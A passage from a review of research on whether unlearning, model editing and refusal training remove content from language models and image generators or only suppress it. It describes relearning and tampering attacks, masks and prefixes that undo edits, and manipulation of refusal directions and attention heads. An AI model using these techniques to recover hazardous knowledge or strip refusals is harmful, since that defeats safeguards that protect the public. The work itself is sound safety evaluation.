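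Loosening the 5% limit did not help much. In the experiment with dates, Deeb and Roger made RMU so strong that accuracy on the retain questions fell to 25%, and retraining still brought back most of the dates. Retraining often recovered the facts even when they dropped the retain term. So the need to protect other behaviour does not explain why these methods failed to remove the facts.

### The exception for facts learned in fine-tuning

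The fourth collection consisted of made-up people with random birth years, which the model learned in fine-tuning. RMU's recovery rate was again high, but the rates for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers were below 35%. Accuracy on V for these two methods must also have been below 35%, because the original model cannot score above 100%. Deeb and Roger gave the same retraining to a model that had never seen any of the birthdays, and its best score was 31.2%. The margin of error was up to 5.5 points, so the models unlearned with these two methods were hardly distinguishable from one that had never had the information.

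This is the best-controlled result in the paper and the least discouraging. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially and is therefore easier to reverse. If that is right, benchmarks such as TOFU, which plant their target by fine-tuning, make unlearning look more durable than it would be for knowledge from pretraining. But Deeb and Roger tested only one collection planted this way, and their explanation remains a guess.

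The birthday data also show how fragile the test is. In an early version, a few names appeared more than once with different birth years, and retraining did recover the birthdays. After a reviewer asked about duplicate names, Deeb and Roger replaced them, and most of the recovery disappeared for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers. For dates, exam questions and WMDP, nobody can guarantee as strictly that the facts are independent of each other, and the paper doesn't report results for a model that never learned them.

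Deeb and Roger also checked whether their test could detect facts they knew were still in the model. They first taught a model the random birthdays by training only the first half of its layers. Then they trained only the second half to forget some people's birthdays and keep others', so the forgotten facts had to remain in the untouched layers. Forgetting only some of the birthdays should make the model suppress each one separately. Accuracy on the forgotten birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining on T quickly returned it to 83%.

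A method could still defeat the test by hiding each fact in a different part of the network, because uncovering one fact would then not uncover the others. The test also does not work for skills, because nobody can divide a skill like writing computer code into two parts where practice on one does not help with the other.

Unlearning can limit recovery, even of knowledge from pretraining. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of split on Llama 3.1, which originally scored 57.6% on cybersecurity questions. RMU lowered this to 28.7%, and retraining on T raised the score on V to 54.6%. The paper's most durable combination of techniques lowered the score to 25.9%, and retraining raised it to only 31.6%, not far above guessing. With this combination, the model's MMLU score was 64.7%, compared with 65.1% originally. Another form of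 retraining might recover more, but by Deeb and Roger's test this method left much less to recover than RMU did.

### Why speed is weaker evidence

Many earlier studies retrained the model on the target itself and counted the steps until accuracy returned. Deeb and Roger point out that nobody knows what count to expect. If accuracy returns after 50 steps, the model may have recovered old knowledge or learned it again. A developer can also make a model slow to train without removing anything from it. Deeb and Roger retrained a model protected by RepNoise, a method designed to resist harmful fine-tuning. After a wide search over training settings, they got accuracy as high as they could get from the unprotected model.

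Relearning speed becomes informative when there is an oracle model to compare with, as in Lee and colleagues' experiment with Korean text. Held-out recovery depends less on this comparison because the answers to V never appear in the retraining data. It still needs one, though, because a model can learn more from retraining than the experimenter expects.

*Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) reports results for ten-class image classifiers trained on data with one class left out. These models scored 0% on the missing class, then between 12% and 54% after a relearning procedure, depending on the class. Without this comparison, a researcher who saw an unlearned model make the same jump might conclude that its weights had still contained the class.

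Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Measure, Don't Optimize*, retrain models on questions about some of TOFU's forgotten authors and test them on others. An answer counts as revived if its overlap with the correct answer rises from below half of the original model's score to at least half. They then subtract the revival rate of a comparison model, which never saw the forgotten authors but went through the same retraining. Only the excess over that rate is evidence of suppression. For example, if 40% of answers revive in the unlearned model and 10% in the comparison model, the excess is 30 percentage points.

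Song and colleagues also tried to predict recovery before any retraining. Their score measures how often words from the forgotten answer can be detected in a model's middle layers when the model does not output them. A higher score predicted that more of the target would return, but not which facts would. When they trained models directly to lower the score, it fell, but more of the target came back after retraining, so the score does not work as a training goal.

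### One set of attacks for unlearning and refusal

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct comparison between two of the four fields. It tests 65 models made with eight methods for unlearning hazardous biology, and nine other models, most of them trained to refuse harmful requests. All 74 descend from the same version of Llama 3. Of the 11 attacks, five change only the prompt and six tamper with the model's activations or weights. Some of those six are short fine-tuning runs.

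The table gives accuracy on WMDP's biology questions for the best model from each of six methods. Guessing would score 25%. The last column gives a score from 0 to 1 for open-ended conversation, which requires fluent writing.

| Method | After unlearning | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack | Conversation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 |
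| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 0.13 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.68 |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 0.71 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.76 |
| Circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 |

ELM trains the model to imitate someone ignorant of the subject, and TAR trains it against simulated attempts at fine-tuning. Circuit breaking best balanced forgetting with general ability, and prompts alone could do little against it, but tampering restored about nine tenths of the accuracy it had removed. Of the eight methods, TAR was the only one for which the best attack restored less than two thirds of the lost accuracy.

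Che and colleagues report that fine-tuning undid the unlearning within 16 steps, although their appendix lists some runs of 25 to 50. A single step raised accuracy by over 25 points for six of the eight methods. They did not hold out part of the target as Deeb and Roger did, and they had no comparison model that lacked the knowledge. But one step is far too little to teach a model expert biology, so most of that gain must have come from knowledge already in the weights. The retraining data need not concern the target, since *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that harmless data can also bring back forgotten content.

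TAR resisted relearning but lost fluency. Che and colleagues therefore call its robustness unremarkable, which is fair as practical advice, since no one would want to use the resulting model. But lost fluency is not enough to explain why TAR resisted. Gradient difference left a model that conversed just as badly (0.13, compared with TAR's 0.12) and had about the same score on MMLU, yet it regained almost all of its biology knowledge. TAR seems to have done something that gradient difference did not.

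### Do the attacks exploit the same weakness?

Che and colleagues arranged the results for the unlearned models in a grid, with a row for each model, a column for each attack, and the gain in accuracy in each cell. They then used principal component analysis to look for a small number of underlying patterns. One component would explain all the variation if the differences between models under one attack were proportional to those under every other attack, and the less the attacks had in common, the more components it would take. Three components explained 89% of the variation for the unlearned models. For the nine other models, where the measure was compliance with harmful requests, three explained 96%.

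The second figure is weak evidence because there are so few models. Once the averages are subtracted, nine models can vary in at most eight independent directions. The three largest components must therefore explain at least three eighths of the variation, and they would usually explain much more even with random numbers. One of the nine models is also unusual because its makers trained it to comply with every request. An attack can add little to a model that already complies, so this model alone could account for much of a component. Che and colleagues caution against drawing strong conclusions from nine models when they discuss whether one kind of attack predicts another.

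The 89% figure has problems too. The 65 models are not independent, since eight snapshots from the same training run resemble one another. The analysis also gives more weight to models that unlearned well, so TAR and gradient difference hardly affect the result.

Even if both percentages were reliable, they would not show that unlearning and refusal share a weakness, because they come from separate analyses, and the three components in one may not resemble the three in the other. A test for a shared weakness would need to include both kinds of model in one grid and use a measure that means the same thing for each.

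Both experiments found that every refusal-trained model could be made to comply, and that fine-tuning was among the most effective ways to do it. Circuit breaking was tested in both and failed in both. Refusal training aims only at suppression, so these results show that the suppression was easy to undo.

Held-out recovery is also harder to interpret for behaviour than for facts. Learning the birthdays in T doesn't help a model guess those in V, but an example of rudeness can teach rudeness in general, and even a model that had never been rude might learn from it. Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, applied the same relearning tests to small models treated with DPO, NPO, RMU and circuit breaking to stop them producing toxic text. They report that these existing methods failed the tests, while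 their own method, which makes activations on toxic and harmless text hard to tell apart, withstood them. The tests compare the methods on a behaviour, but they don't show whether toxicity survived in the weights or the retraining taught it.

### Resistance through collapse

A model that no longer works can easily pass a relearning test. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) retrained models from 11 unlearning methods on part of the target, using the same small amount of retraining for each. TRIAGE measures changes on the target, neighbouring subjects and general text to distinguish targeted changes from general damage. These are some of the results for Llama 3.1, with accuracy before and after retraining. The original model scored 69.8% on the biology questions and 65.7% on general ones.

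| Method | Biology, before → after | General questions, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 32.9% → 69.4% | 64.7% → 64.6% |
| NPO | 52.9% → 69.4% | 62.9% → 64.7% |
| DPO | 64.1% → 69.8% | 64.1% → 65.7% |
| Gradient difference | 24.7% → 27.2% | 24.0% → 25.7% |
| Gradient ascent | 24.7% → 24.7% | 26.8% → 28.7% |

The gradient difference and gradient ascent models answered all questions, including the general ones, at about the level of guessing both before and after training on part of the target. This is why the two methods appear the most robust in the biology column. The first three models still worked, and each regained at least 97% of the biology accuracy it had lost.

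A small gain after retraining can mean that the method removed the knowledge, broke the model or did nothing, and only the scores before retraining distinguish these cases. In the table, DPO's score rose by only 5.7 points, compared with 36.5 for RMU, but DPO had lowered it by only 5.7 points in the first place. On a larger model, Qwen3-32B, almost none of the methods lowered accuracy on the target, so there was almost nothing to recover.

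Collapse does not always prevent recovery. When Ataee and Triantafillou repeated the test on another model, Zephyr-7B, gradient ascent again wrecked general performance, but retraining still raised accuracy on the target by 16.5 points. Deeb and Roger also recovered dates from a model whose retain accuracy had fallen to 25%. They searched for the most effective retraining, whereas Ataee and Triantafillou used one fixed, modest amount and acknowledge that more retraining would recover more from every model. Some collapsed models that seem to have lost the target knowledge may need more retraining before they can answer any questions.

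### Bringing back erased image concepts

The evidence is thinner for image generators. In *Erased or Dormant?*, Liu and Zhang (2025) used ESD and UCE to erase ten kinds of object from Stable Diffusion, then tried to restore each one by fine-tuning. One test reversed the ESD objective to push the model towards the erased concept. The other used DreamBooth, a standard technique for teaching an image generator a new subject from a few pictures. They used an image classifier to measure how often the generated pictures contained the right object.

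| Erasure method | Original model | After erasure | After reversed ESD | After DreamBooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 74.9% | 0.5% | 76.7% | 47.0% |
| UCE | 74.9% | 11.2% | 48.8% | 58.3% |

ESD erased concepts more thoroughly than the other method, but reversing its objective undid the erasure completely. Each reactivation took under seven minutes on one graphics card. Liu and Zhang conclude that both methods suppress concepts without eliminating them.

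The DreamBooth results do not support that conclusion well. DreamBooth can teach a model things it has never seen, such as a particular pet, so an object would be expected to return after training on pictures of it even if erasure had been perfect. Liu and Zhang did not run the same training on a generator that had never been trained on the object. Some of their figures suggest that the training did more than reactivate dormant concepts. For Caravaggio's style, the similarity score was 0.226 in the original model, 0.099 after ESD and 0.971 after DreamBooth, more than four times the original level. Accuracy on golf balls instead fell, from 68.5% after UCE to 15% after DreamBooth.

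Reversed ESD is the better test in principle because it needs no pictures of the target. It trains the model towards predictions about the concept from either the erased model or the original, but Liu and Zhang do not make clear which. If the predictions come from the erased model, the concept must have survived there, whereas training on the original's predictions copies the concept back in.

An image version of Deeb and Roger's experiment would avoid both problems. A researcher could erase many unrelated painters at once, retrain on pictures by half of them, and check whether the styles of the other half return. The researcher would still need to compare the result with a generator that had never seen those painters, because training on some styles may make others easier to imitate.

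### Which results can be compared

Numbers from the same experiment can be compared if the models still work. Che and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods on the same starting model with the same set of attacks, so it is fair to conclude that the attacks recovered less from RMU than from ELM. The methods in the TRIAGE table can also be compared with each other. So can ESD and UCE, with the reservations above.

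The same method can produce different results in different experiments. Models trained with RMU regained about 70% of their lost accuracy in Che and colleagues' biology test, 90% in Xiao and colleagues' cybersecurity test and 99% in Ataee and Triantafillou's biology test. The teams used different versions of Llama, applied RMU at different strengths and retrained the models in different ways. A gap of 20 or 30 points between methods tested in separate papers may therefore come entirely from differences between the experiments.

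Percentages from different fields are even harder to compare. Deeb and Roger's 88% is a ratio of scores on questions left out of the retraining. The 76.7% for ESD is how often a classifier recognised an object that the retraining was meant to restore, and the refusal experiments measure willingness to comply. All three kinds of target returned quickly, but only the first result measures recovery of material left out of the retraining. The experiments on hazardous knowledge lack a comparison with a model whose developers filtered that material out before training. None of these experiments tested model editing, so the case that editing suppresses facts depends more on what researchers have found inside edited models.

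## What inside the model holds the target back?

If a method only suppresses its target, something in the changed model must keep the target from reaching the output. Take that block away, and the target should return without any retraining on it. Model editing is the easiest place to try this, because a formula gives exactly what the edit adds to the weights. For any key k, a layer edited with ROME returns

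Ŵk = Wk + s(v\* − Wk\*), where s = (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

The layer returns v\* for the edited subject's own key, where s is 1, and roughly what it did before for an unrelated key, where s is near 0. So ROME fully overwrites the one entry it edits. The old answer can still survive in other layers if they also hold the fact, and it can come back from the edited layer if something shifts the subject's key so that s falls.

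Anyone who has the original weights can undo the edit by subtracting the term it added, so undoing it this way doesn't show whether the edit suppressed the target. A single change that undoes many edits at once, without being designed for any one of them, is more informative.

### One mask for thousands of edits

Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, looked for a set of weights on which every edit depends. Their mask assigns a one or a zero to each weight in the edited matrix. A one keeps the weight as it is after the edit, and a zero switches it off. They trained one mask on 3,000 ROME edits, each in its own copy of the edited matrix, and kept all the weights frozen. The loss has three terms:

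loss = β × (distance from the original model's predictions) + max(0, share switched off − limit) + max(0, margin − log(P(old answer) / P(new answer)))

The first term keeps the mask from badly damaging the model. The second is zero unless the mask switches off more than a set share of the weights, and the third is zero once the old answer is ahead of the new one by a set margin. Because this training uses the old answers, success on the 3,000 training edits proves little. Holmov and colleagues therefore tested the mask on 1,700 edits to other facts of the same ten kinds. For MEMIT, they inserted 1,000 facts together, trained a mask on one of the edited layers, and tested it on 1,000 different facts.

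| Edited model | Share of layer switched off | Old answer outranks new | Top prediction same as before the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 82% | 77% |
| ROME, Llama 3.2 | 10.0% | 79% | 72% |
| ROME, Qwen 2.5 | 15.3% | 68% | 66% |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 74% | 78% |
| MEMIT, Llama 3.2 | 8.8% | 78% | 65% |
| MEMIT, Qwen 2.5 | 7.9% | 70% | 60% |

Without the mask, the old answer outranked the new one in at most 7.2% of cases. The mask doesn't seem to work by damaging the model overall. After ROME raised GPT-2 XL's perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text) from 17.8 to 44.5, the mask lowered it to 25.7. With MEMIT, the mask did some damage, the most on Llama 3.2, where perplexity rose from 10.8 to 12.5.

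The mask mostly switches off weights that the edits hardly changed, which complicates the idea that the edits all rely on changing the same weights. In GPT-2 XL, the average change at the masked positions was about a tenth of the average over the whole matrix, and only 18% of the masked weights were among those that ROME had changed strongly. The masked weights cluster in a few of the layer's 1,600 outputs, one of which lost three quarters of its weights. So the masked weights seem to belong to outputs through which the edits take effect, and these need not be where the edits made their largest changes.

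Holmov and colleagues also left the mask in place while ROME made new edits. The success rate fell from 98% to 38%. They take this as proof that edits need these weights, which is too strong because more than a third of the edits still worked. They report no comparison with a random mask of the same size, so some of the drop could come from masking any tenth of the layer's weights.

### A louder signal or more attention?

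Holmov and colleagues propose that edits succeed by drawing excess attention. In their account, the edited layer writes an unusually strong signal for the new answer, and attention in later layers picks it up. The new answer then outranks the old one, which the model still holds. To test this, they measured how much each attention and feed-forward component adds to an answer's score. They used the logit lens, which converts activations from the middle of a model into word probabilities as if they came from the last layer.

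In GPT-2 XL, the edited layer's contribution was 35 times its normal size, and attention contributions jumped in the layers just after it. In Llama 3.2, the edited layer's contribution was only a little larger than normal, and attention contributions jumped much later, in layers 19 to 21. Feed-forward parts after the edited layer behaved much the same for old and new answers. With the mask on, the jumps in attention contributions shrank or vanished.

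These measurements fit the proposal, but they also fit a more mundane explanation. An attention head's contribution depends on how strongly it attends to a token and on what it copies from there. If the edited layer writes a signal 35 times larger, the contribution will grow even if the head attends exactly as before. Holmov and colleagues measured contributions, so they can't distinguish between the two explanations. They do cite earlier work that found excessive attention scores on edited subjects, which favours their proposal.

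The Llama result is also harder to interpret. After the edit, the new answer had an average probability of about 0.0002, compared with 0.00002 for the old answer before the edit. The new answer was therefore still very unlikely, whereas in GPT-2 XL it became dominant, with the average rising from 0.045 to 0.87.

### Old answers that return in context

An edit can also fail without any tampering. In *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) call an edit superficial when the model gives the new answer to a plain question but goes back to the old one when other text comes first. The text they tested was an encyclopedia summary of the old answer, a repetition of it, or a question that mentioned it. After editing with AlphaEdit, Llama 3 gave the new answer to every plain question, but gave the old answer 72.5% of the time when the encyclopedia summary came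 first. The figure was 55% for ROME and 53% for MEMIT.

Xie and colleagues built the test from cases in which a model edited with ROME, MEMIT or a third method had already gone back to the old answer, so those failure rates don't apply to edits in general. The added text also names or describes the old answer, so the model might be copying it. Putting a third answer in that text, one that was never true, would help distinguish copying from recall.

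Xie and colleagues ran the edited model with and without the extra text, then copied activations at the last token from the run with the text into the run without it. When they did this in late layers, the old answer became more likely than the new one. They traced the effect to certain attention heads (units within an attention layer that each determine which tokens to draw information from and what to copy) whose output alone favored the old answer. In one head, a twentieth of the output directions was enough to put the old answer among the top five decoded words in 64% of cases, compared with under 5% for the new answer.

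Switching off these heads in the ROME-edited Llama 3 cut the old answer's probability from 57% to 36% and raised the new answer's from 16% to 21%. The old answer was still more likely, so other parts of the model must also contribute to it.

This result differs from that of Holmov and colleagues, who found late attention carrying the new answer, but the prompts also differ. Late attention seems to pass on whichever answer the earlier layers and the context make available, so it seems to carry answers to the output more than it blocks them. The feed-forward results are harder to reconcile. Holmov and colleagues believe that the feed-forward layers still encode the old fact, whereas Xie and colleagues found that these layers lowered the old answer's probability.

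### Could the recovery signal supply the answer itself?

The mask changes the weights, so it could be building the old answer back in. In *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026) left the weights alone. Their method, MEMENTO, learns a short prefix (a few lists of numbers that go in front of the question as if they were words). They trained it on 1,000 edited facts and tested it on 1,000 others, with three language models and five editing methods. With the prefix, the edited model's top prediction matched the unedited model's for 80% of the held-out facts on average. In the same comparison, One Mask reached 73% and a version of the prefix made of ordinary text reached 49%.

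A prefix trained on one editing method also worked on the others, at 79% on average. All five methods compute keys and values the way MEMIT does, which makes this result less impressive.

MEMENTO seems to work by changing the subject's key. Baser and colleagues measured how much MEMIT's edit adds at the edited layers, which corresponds to the term with s in the formula above. With the prefix in place, this amount fell by 82% in GPT-2 XL, 87% in GPT-J and 64% in Llama 3. The edit is still in the weights, but the subject's key no longer matches it well. This can't be the whole explanation, because the term shrank about as much for facts that did not come back.

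The sceptic's objection also applies to prefixes. Both the mask and the prefix learn from old answers, and the answers repeat. The mask's 3,000 training facts share 236 correct answers. If the mask learns from a set of facts about people's native languages that French is often right, it could reverse some held-out edits without using anything the model remembers about the person.

Holmov and colleagues tried the mask on ten kinds of fact that were absent from its training. It reversed 77% of ROME edits in GPT-2 XL, which is good evidence. It also reversed 59% in Llama 3.2, but this is weak evidence because a model that ranked the two answers at random would score 50%.

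Their better control involves no training. They switched off the 30% of weights that ROME had changed most, and the old answer outranked the new one in over 90% of cases. Finding those weights requires the original model, but they got the same result by switching off the largest weights in the edited matrix, about 40% of them in GPT-2 XL and 50% in Llama, regardless of how much the edit had changed them. This rule uses no information about the answers, so it can't supply the old one. It also badly damages the edited layer, which suggests that the preference for the old answer comes largely from elsewhere in the model.

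As a check, Baser and colleagues also applied both signals to unedited models. The mask lowered factual accuracy in nearly every case, so it can't be reversing edits by making the model better at facts in general. The prefix raised accuracy from 36% to 55% on average. It may draw out facts that the model stores but rarely outputs, as Baser and colleagues suggest, or training may have fitted it to the kind of answer these questions usually have. Either way, part of MEMENTO's 80% may come from this general boost rather than from getting past the edit.

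The 80% figure measures matches with the unedited model's top prediction, right or wrong, so it also doesn't mean that 80% of the true facts came back. Unedited GPT-2 XL answered only 22% of such questions correctly, so most of the matches must be with wrong answers or filler. If the most likely next word was "the" before the edit, getting "the" back counts as a recovery.

Neither experiment includes a model that never knew the facts, the control that made Deeb and Roger's birthday experiment so informative. Even without that control, the untrained rule is hard to explain if ROME had removed the old answers from the model. So ROME's edit is a separable addition that overrides a fact the model still largely holds, and the same is probably true of related methods.

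### Neurons that oppose the answer

Unlearning by gradient descent has no formula for what it adds to the model, so researchers must search the finished model for whatever blocks the answer. Xie and colleagues applied their analysis to unlearned Llama 3.2 models that still produced the forgotten answer in some contexts. They again found late attention heads that carried the answer, and removing the 10% of output directions that mattered most lowered its probability from 54% to 29%. But removing the parts that carry an answer would make it less likely in any model, unlearned or not, so this result doesn't identify what blocks the answer.

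Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, looked for the block itself. They gave each neuron (for them, a single number in a layer's activations) a score:

score = activation × gradient of the answer's probability with respect to that activation

A neuron's score is positive if the neuron supports the answer and negative if it opposes it. If a neuron has a score of 0.5, unlearning can make the answer less likely by lowering that score to 0.1, or by leaving it alone and giving another neuron a score of −0.4. Both have about the same effect on the output, but only the first changes the stored knowledge.

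Yang and colleagues compared scores before and after unlearning on FaithUn, a set of questions about celebrities. For most methods, opposing scores grew more than supporting scores shrank. They call the neurons responsible "spurious unlearning neurons". With gradient difference, these neurons appeared mainly in the query and key parts of attention, which determine how strongly one token attends to another.

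The logit lens gave a second sign that the knowledge was hidden. Yang and colleagues used it in the middle layers to choose between the right answer and a random wrong one. A model that had lost its knowledge should have scored 50%, but the score after gradient difference was about 20%. Always picking the other option would be right about 80% of the time, so the layers still carry information about the answer. Unlearning may have added some of that information, since it trains on the answers it is supposed to remove.

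Their fix, called Ssiuu, adds a penalty to gradient difference:

loss = (gradient difference loss) + λ × Σ(previous score − current score)²

The sum covers only weights with negative scores. The method scores weights here instead of activations because it is faster. Since opposition to the answer can't easily grow, training has to lower the answer's probability by weakening its support. The table shows how much forgotten knowledge returned on held-out questions after retraining on a tenth of the forget set. FaithUn scores are accuracies and were zero before retraining. TOFU scores measure overlap with the correct answer and were between 14 and 20 before retraining.

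| Method | FaithUn, Llama 3.2 | FaithUn, Qwen 2.5 | TOFU, Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 48.1 | 27.8 | 45.4 |
| RMU | 52.6 | 42.1 | 88.0 |
| NPO | 18.3 | 23.3 | (model collapsed) |
| Ssiuu | 14.8 | 4.8 | 31.8 |

Ssiuu left less forgotten knowledge to recover than plain gradient difference in every column, without hurting retained knowledge. This is better evidence than the scores alone, because training can improve scores without removing any knowledge, as Song and colleagues found with their own. But FaithUn's forget set has only about 33 questions, so Ssiuu's lead over NPO on Llama 3.2 is about one question. When Yang and colleagues retrained on 30% of the forget set, Ssiuu's score on Qwen rose from 4.8 to 29.4.

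The obvious next experiment is to switch off the spurious neurons and see whether the answers return. Holmov and colleagues did the equivalent for edits, but Yang and colleagues did not do it for unlearning. Their neurons plausibly block the answers, but nobody has yet tested this by switching them off. Ssiuu's success doesn't show that the neurons are responsible, because its penalty also spread the supporting scores from the last layers to a broad range of layers.

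### When the model itself is broken

Some unlearned models do not recover, which might look as if the target was removed. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared models that recovered with models that did not in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*. They put Yi-6B, a language model with six billion weights, through 100 unlearning requests in a row and then retrained it briefly on everything it was meant to forget. The table gives its accuracy at predicting text when the unlearning method was gradient ascent.

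| Size of training steps | Forget set, before → after retraining | Retain set, before → after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 78.9% | 65.5% |
| Small | 16.8% → 80.8% | 14.4% → 65.2% |
| Ten times larger | 0.0% → 2.1% | 0.0% → 1.8% |

Accuracy collapsed in both cases, so the scores before retraining could not be used to tell which model could recover, but the activations could. Xu and colleagues measured how similarly two models arrange the same inputs, layer by layer. The unlearned model remained close to the original after small steps, but larger steps moved its deep layers far from the original, and retraining did not bring them back.

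They attribute the first case to small weight changes in sensitive places. Where the gradient of an answer's log-probability is large, as it can be near the output, a tiny change in the weights can ruin the answer while earlier layers still represent the text much as before. When large changes spread over many layers, their effects compound.

But the irreversible cases are not examples of successful unlearning, because performance on the retain set was destroyed too. Xu and colleagues use the unqualified term "irreversible forgetting" only for permanent loss confined to the forget set, and none of the runs in their main results achieved it.

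Xu and colleagues' reversible cases are also weaker evidence of suppression than they seem. The retraining data included the forget set, so the model could have relearned some of it. The similarity measures describe the overall arrangement of activations, so a model could permanently lose one person's birthday without any visible effect on them. The paper does establish that most of the machinery was still working in the models that recovered. That could explain why performance on the retain set returned, but it doesn't prove that a particular fact had stayed in the weights.

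### The refusal direction

Refusal tuning is supposed to add a block, so the question here is how simple that block is. Research from 2024 found that refusal in chat models depended largely on one direction in activation space. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, asked whether this direction depends on how a model learned to refuse. They took three models of eight or nine billion weights (Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen3) and trained each in three ways: on plain refusals, on refusals preceded by written reasoning, and on pairs of better and worse answers using ORPO, a preference method.

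The direction was the average activation on harmful prompts minus the average on harmless ones. The three kinds of training gave different directions in all three models. The directions from plain refusals and ORPO were more similar to each other than either was to the one from reasoning. ORPO used a different set of prompts from the other two methods, so shared data alone does not explain this similarity.

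The components that affected refusal also varied by model and training method. Nguyen and colleagues identified them by swapping activations between harmful and harmless prompts, one component at a time. In Llama, the largest effect after plain refusal training came from one attention head, which worked against refusal. After training with reasoning, the largest effect came from a single feed-forward component, and after ORPO the effects were spread over several components. In Gemma, the effects were spread fairly evenly after both plain refusal training and ORPO. In Qwen, feed-forward components mattered most after every type of training.

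A single direction still partly controls refusal in Gemma. Adding it to the activations of the reasoning-trained model lowered the attack success rate by 18.8 percentage points, and the model's general knowledge held steady. Pushing the ORPO model the other way reduced refusals of harmless prompts from 31.2% to 20.4%. In Llama, the same kind of push ruined the model before it had a useful effect. In the version given plain refusal training, accuracy on general questions fell from 35.5% to zero. The direction in Llama overlaps with things the model needs for other work, so it can't be separated from them in practice.

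These results complicate the 2024 finding without refuting it. If refusal depends on a direction, removing that direction should stop refusal, but the main experiments only push along it. The method also can't show how many directions there are, because subtracting one average from another always gives one. Nguyen and colleagues cite later studies that found several independent refusal directions, and treat their own as an approximation.

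Refusal can also be held back. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, trained a simple classifier to estimate from a model's activations how likely it was to refuse. In several reasoning models with poor safety records, the estimate stayed high while the model reasoned about a harmful request, then dropped sharply in the last few tokens before the answer. A small number of attention heads pushed the estimate down, and switching off 3% of the heads cut the success rate of attacks to below 10%. Developers trained these models to reason, not to stop refusing, so a component that blocks a learned behaviour can arise without any forget term aimed at it.

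### One mechanism or several?

Attention comes up in every one of these studies, but this is weak evidence for a common mechanism. Attention is the only part of a transformer that moves information between tokens, so almost anything that changes an answer about a subject named earlier in the prompt will show up there. The details also differ between methods. ROME and MEMIT leave the attention weights unchanged and write a strong new signal in a feed-forward layer, which attention then passes on. Gradient difference seems to build up opposition to the target inside attention itself, and the parts that produce refusal vary with the model and the training.

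The experiments also differ in strength. Holmov and colleagues and Yin and colleagues switched off a suspected block and saw the old behaviour return. For unlearning, the evidence consists of scores and a promising fix. For ordinary refusal tuning, it comes from pushing models along a direction that works well in one model and badly in another.

The evidence so far fits several mechanisms with a similar outcome better than a single shared one. ROME, MEMIT and their close relatives may well share a mechanism, since in Baser and colleagues' tests a mask trained on one editing method restored 70% of predictions on average when applied to another. If all the methods relied on one shared inhibitor, such a mask should also affect unlearned and refusal-tuned models, but nobody has shown that it does.

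This literature barely covers image generators, apart from some work on attention heads. Neither Gandikota and colleagues' tests of different layers nor Liu and Zhang's reactivation experiments isolate a mechanism that blocks the target. UCE would be a natural method to examine for one, because its update has the same form as MEMIT's. A researcher could erase a few hundred artists, train one mask over the edited cross-attention matrices to bring back half of them, and see whether the other half also return.

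## Why can harmless training undo the change?

People who download a model usually train it further for their own purposes, such as answering customers' questions or drawing a particular dog. This ordinary fine-tuning can restore the target even if they don't want it back or don't know that a developer suppressed it.

The arithmetic of a gradient step suggests one reason. Write g_b for the gradient of the loss on the harmless data and g_t for the gradient of the loss on the target, both in the changed model. A training step of size η moves the weights by −ηg_b, so

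change in target loss ≈ −η g_b·g_t

If the dot product is positive, training on the harmless data also makes the target more likely. But this can recover the content only if it is still in the weights. Overlapping gradients can teach a model how answers about authors usually sound, but not an author's name that the model never learned.

### Jogging an unlearned model's memory

In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024, presented at ICLR 2025), Hu, Fu and colleagues retrained unlearned models on text that was related to the target but did not contain the answers. In one test, they used gradient ascent to unlearn ten of TOFU's fictional authors, retrained the model on material that named one book by each author, and then asked for the others. The model named them in 40% of cases at one point in the retraining and in 20% later on. A control model that had never been trained on these authors received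 the same retraining and named none of the books, which rules out the possibility that the retraining text revealed the titles. The percentages are rough because the test covers only ten authors. When the unlearning was lighter, recovery exceeded 70%.

A second test is closer to what an innocent user might do. The researchers retrained the model on general background about subjects that come up in WMDP, using a language model to filter out any answers. They then asked it 70 WMDP questions without the multiple-choice options, and GPT-4 scored the replies from 1 to 10. The original model averaged 5.92.

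| Unlearning method | After unlearning | After benign retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 1.67 | 5.20 |
| Gradient difference | 1.09 | 5.20 |
| NPO | 1.00 | 5.08 |

These models had unlearned through LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training small added matrices and freezing the original weights. Updating all the weights during unlearning did no better. In that case, the score was 1.27 after unlearning with gradient ascent and rose to 6.2 after retraining.

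The scores probably exaggerate how much hazardous knowledge came back. GPT-4 judged how well each reply addressed the question, and Hu and colleagues show an example reply from an unlearned model that is mostly broken word fragments. Retraining on almost any well-written text would repair some of that, and a fluent reply on the right subject scores better than gibberish even if it is wrong. Results for RMU also depended on the test. The model's multiple-choice answers came back easily, but the researchers could not get it to complete sentences about the target.

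Their explanation is that unlearning makes each word of the forgotten text less likely without breaking the links between words. To test this, they taught a model lists of first names in which "Anthony" was often followed by "Mark", and then unlearned the lists. They then retrained the model on text that stopped at "Anthony". The longest retraining brought "Mark" back in every test when the pair had occurred seven times in the original lists, in 23% of tests when it had occurred three times, and in none when it had occurred once.

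They also tried retraining on other text. Lists of women's names restored the pair in 20% of tests and gibberish in 9%, and they conclude that related text works better. But Japanese text ending in "Anthony", a name that should have helped the model recall the pair, also restored it in only 9% of tests.

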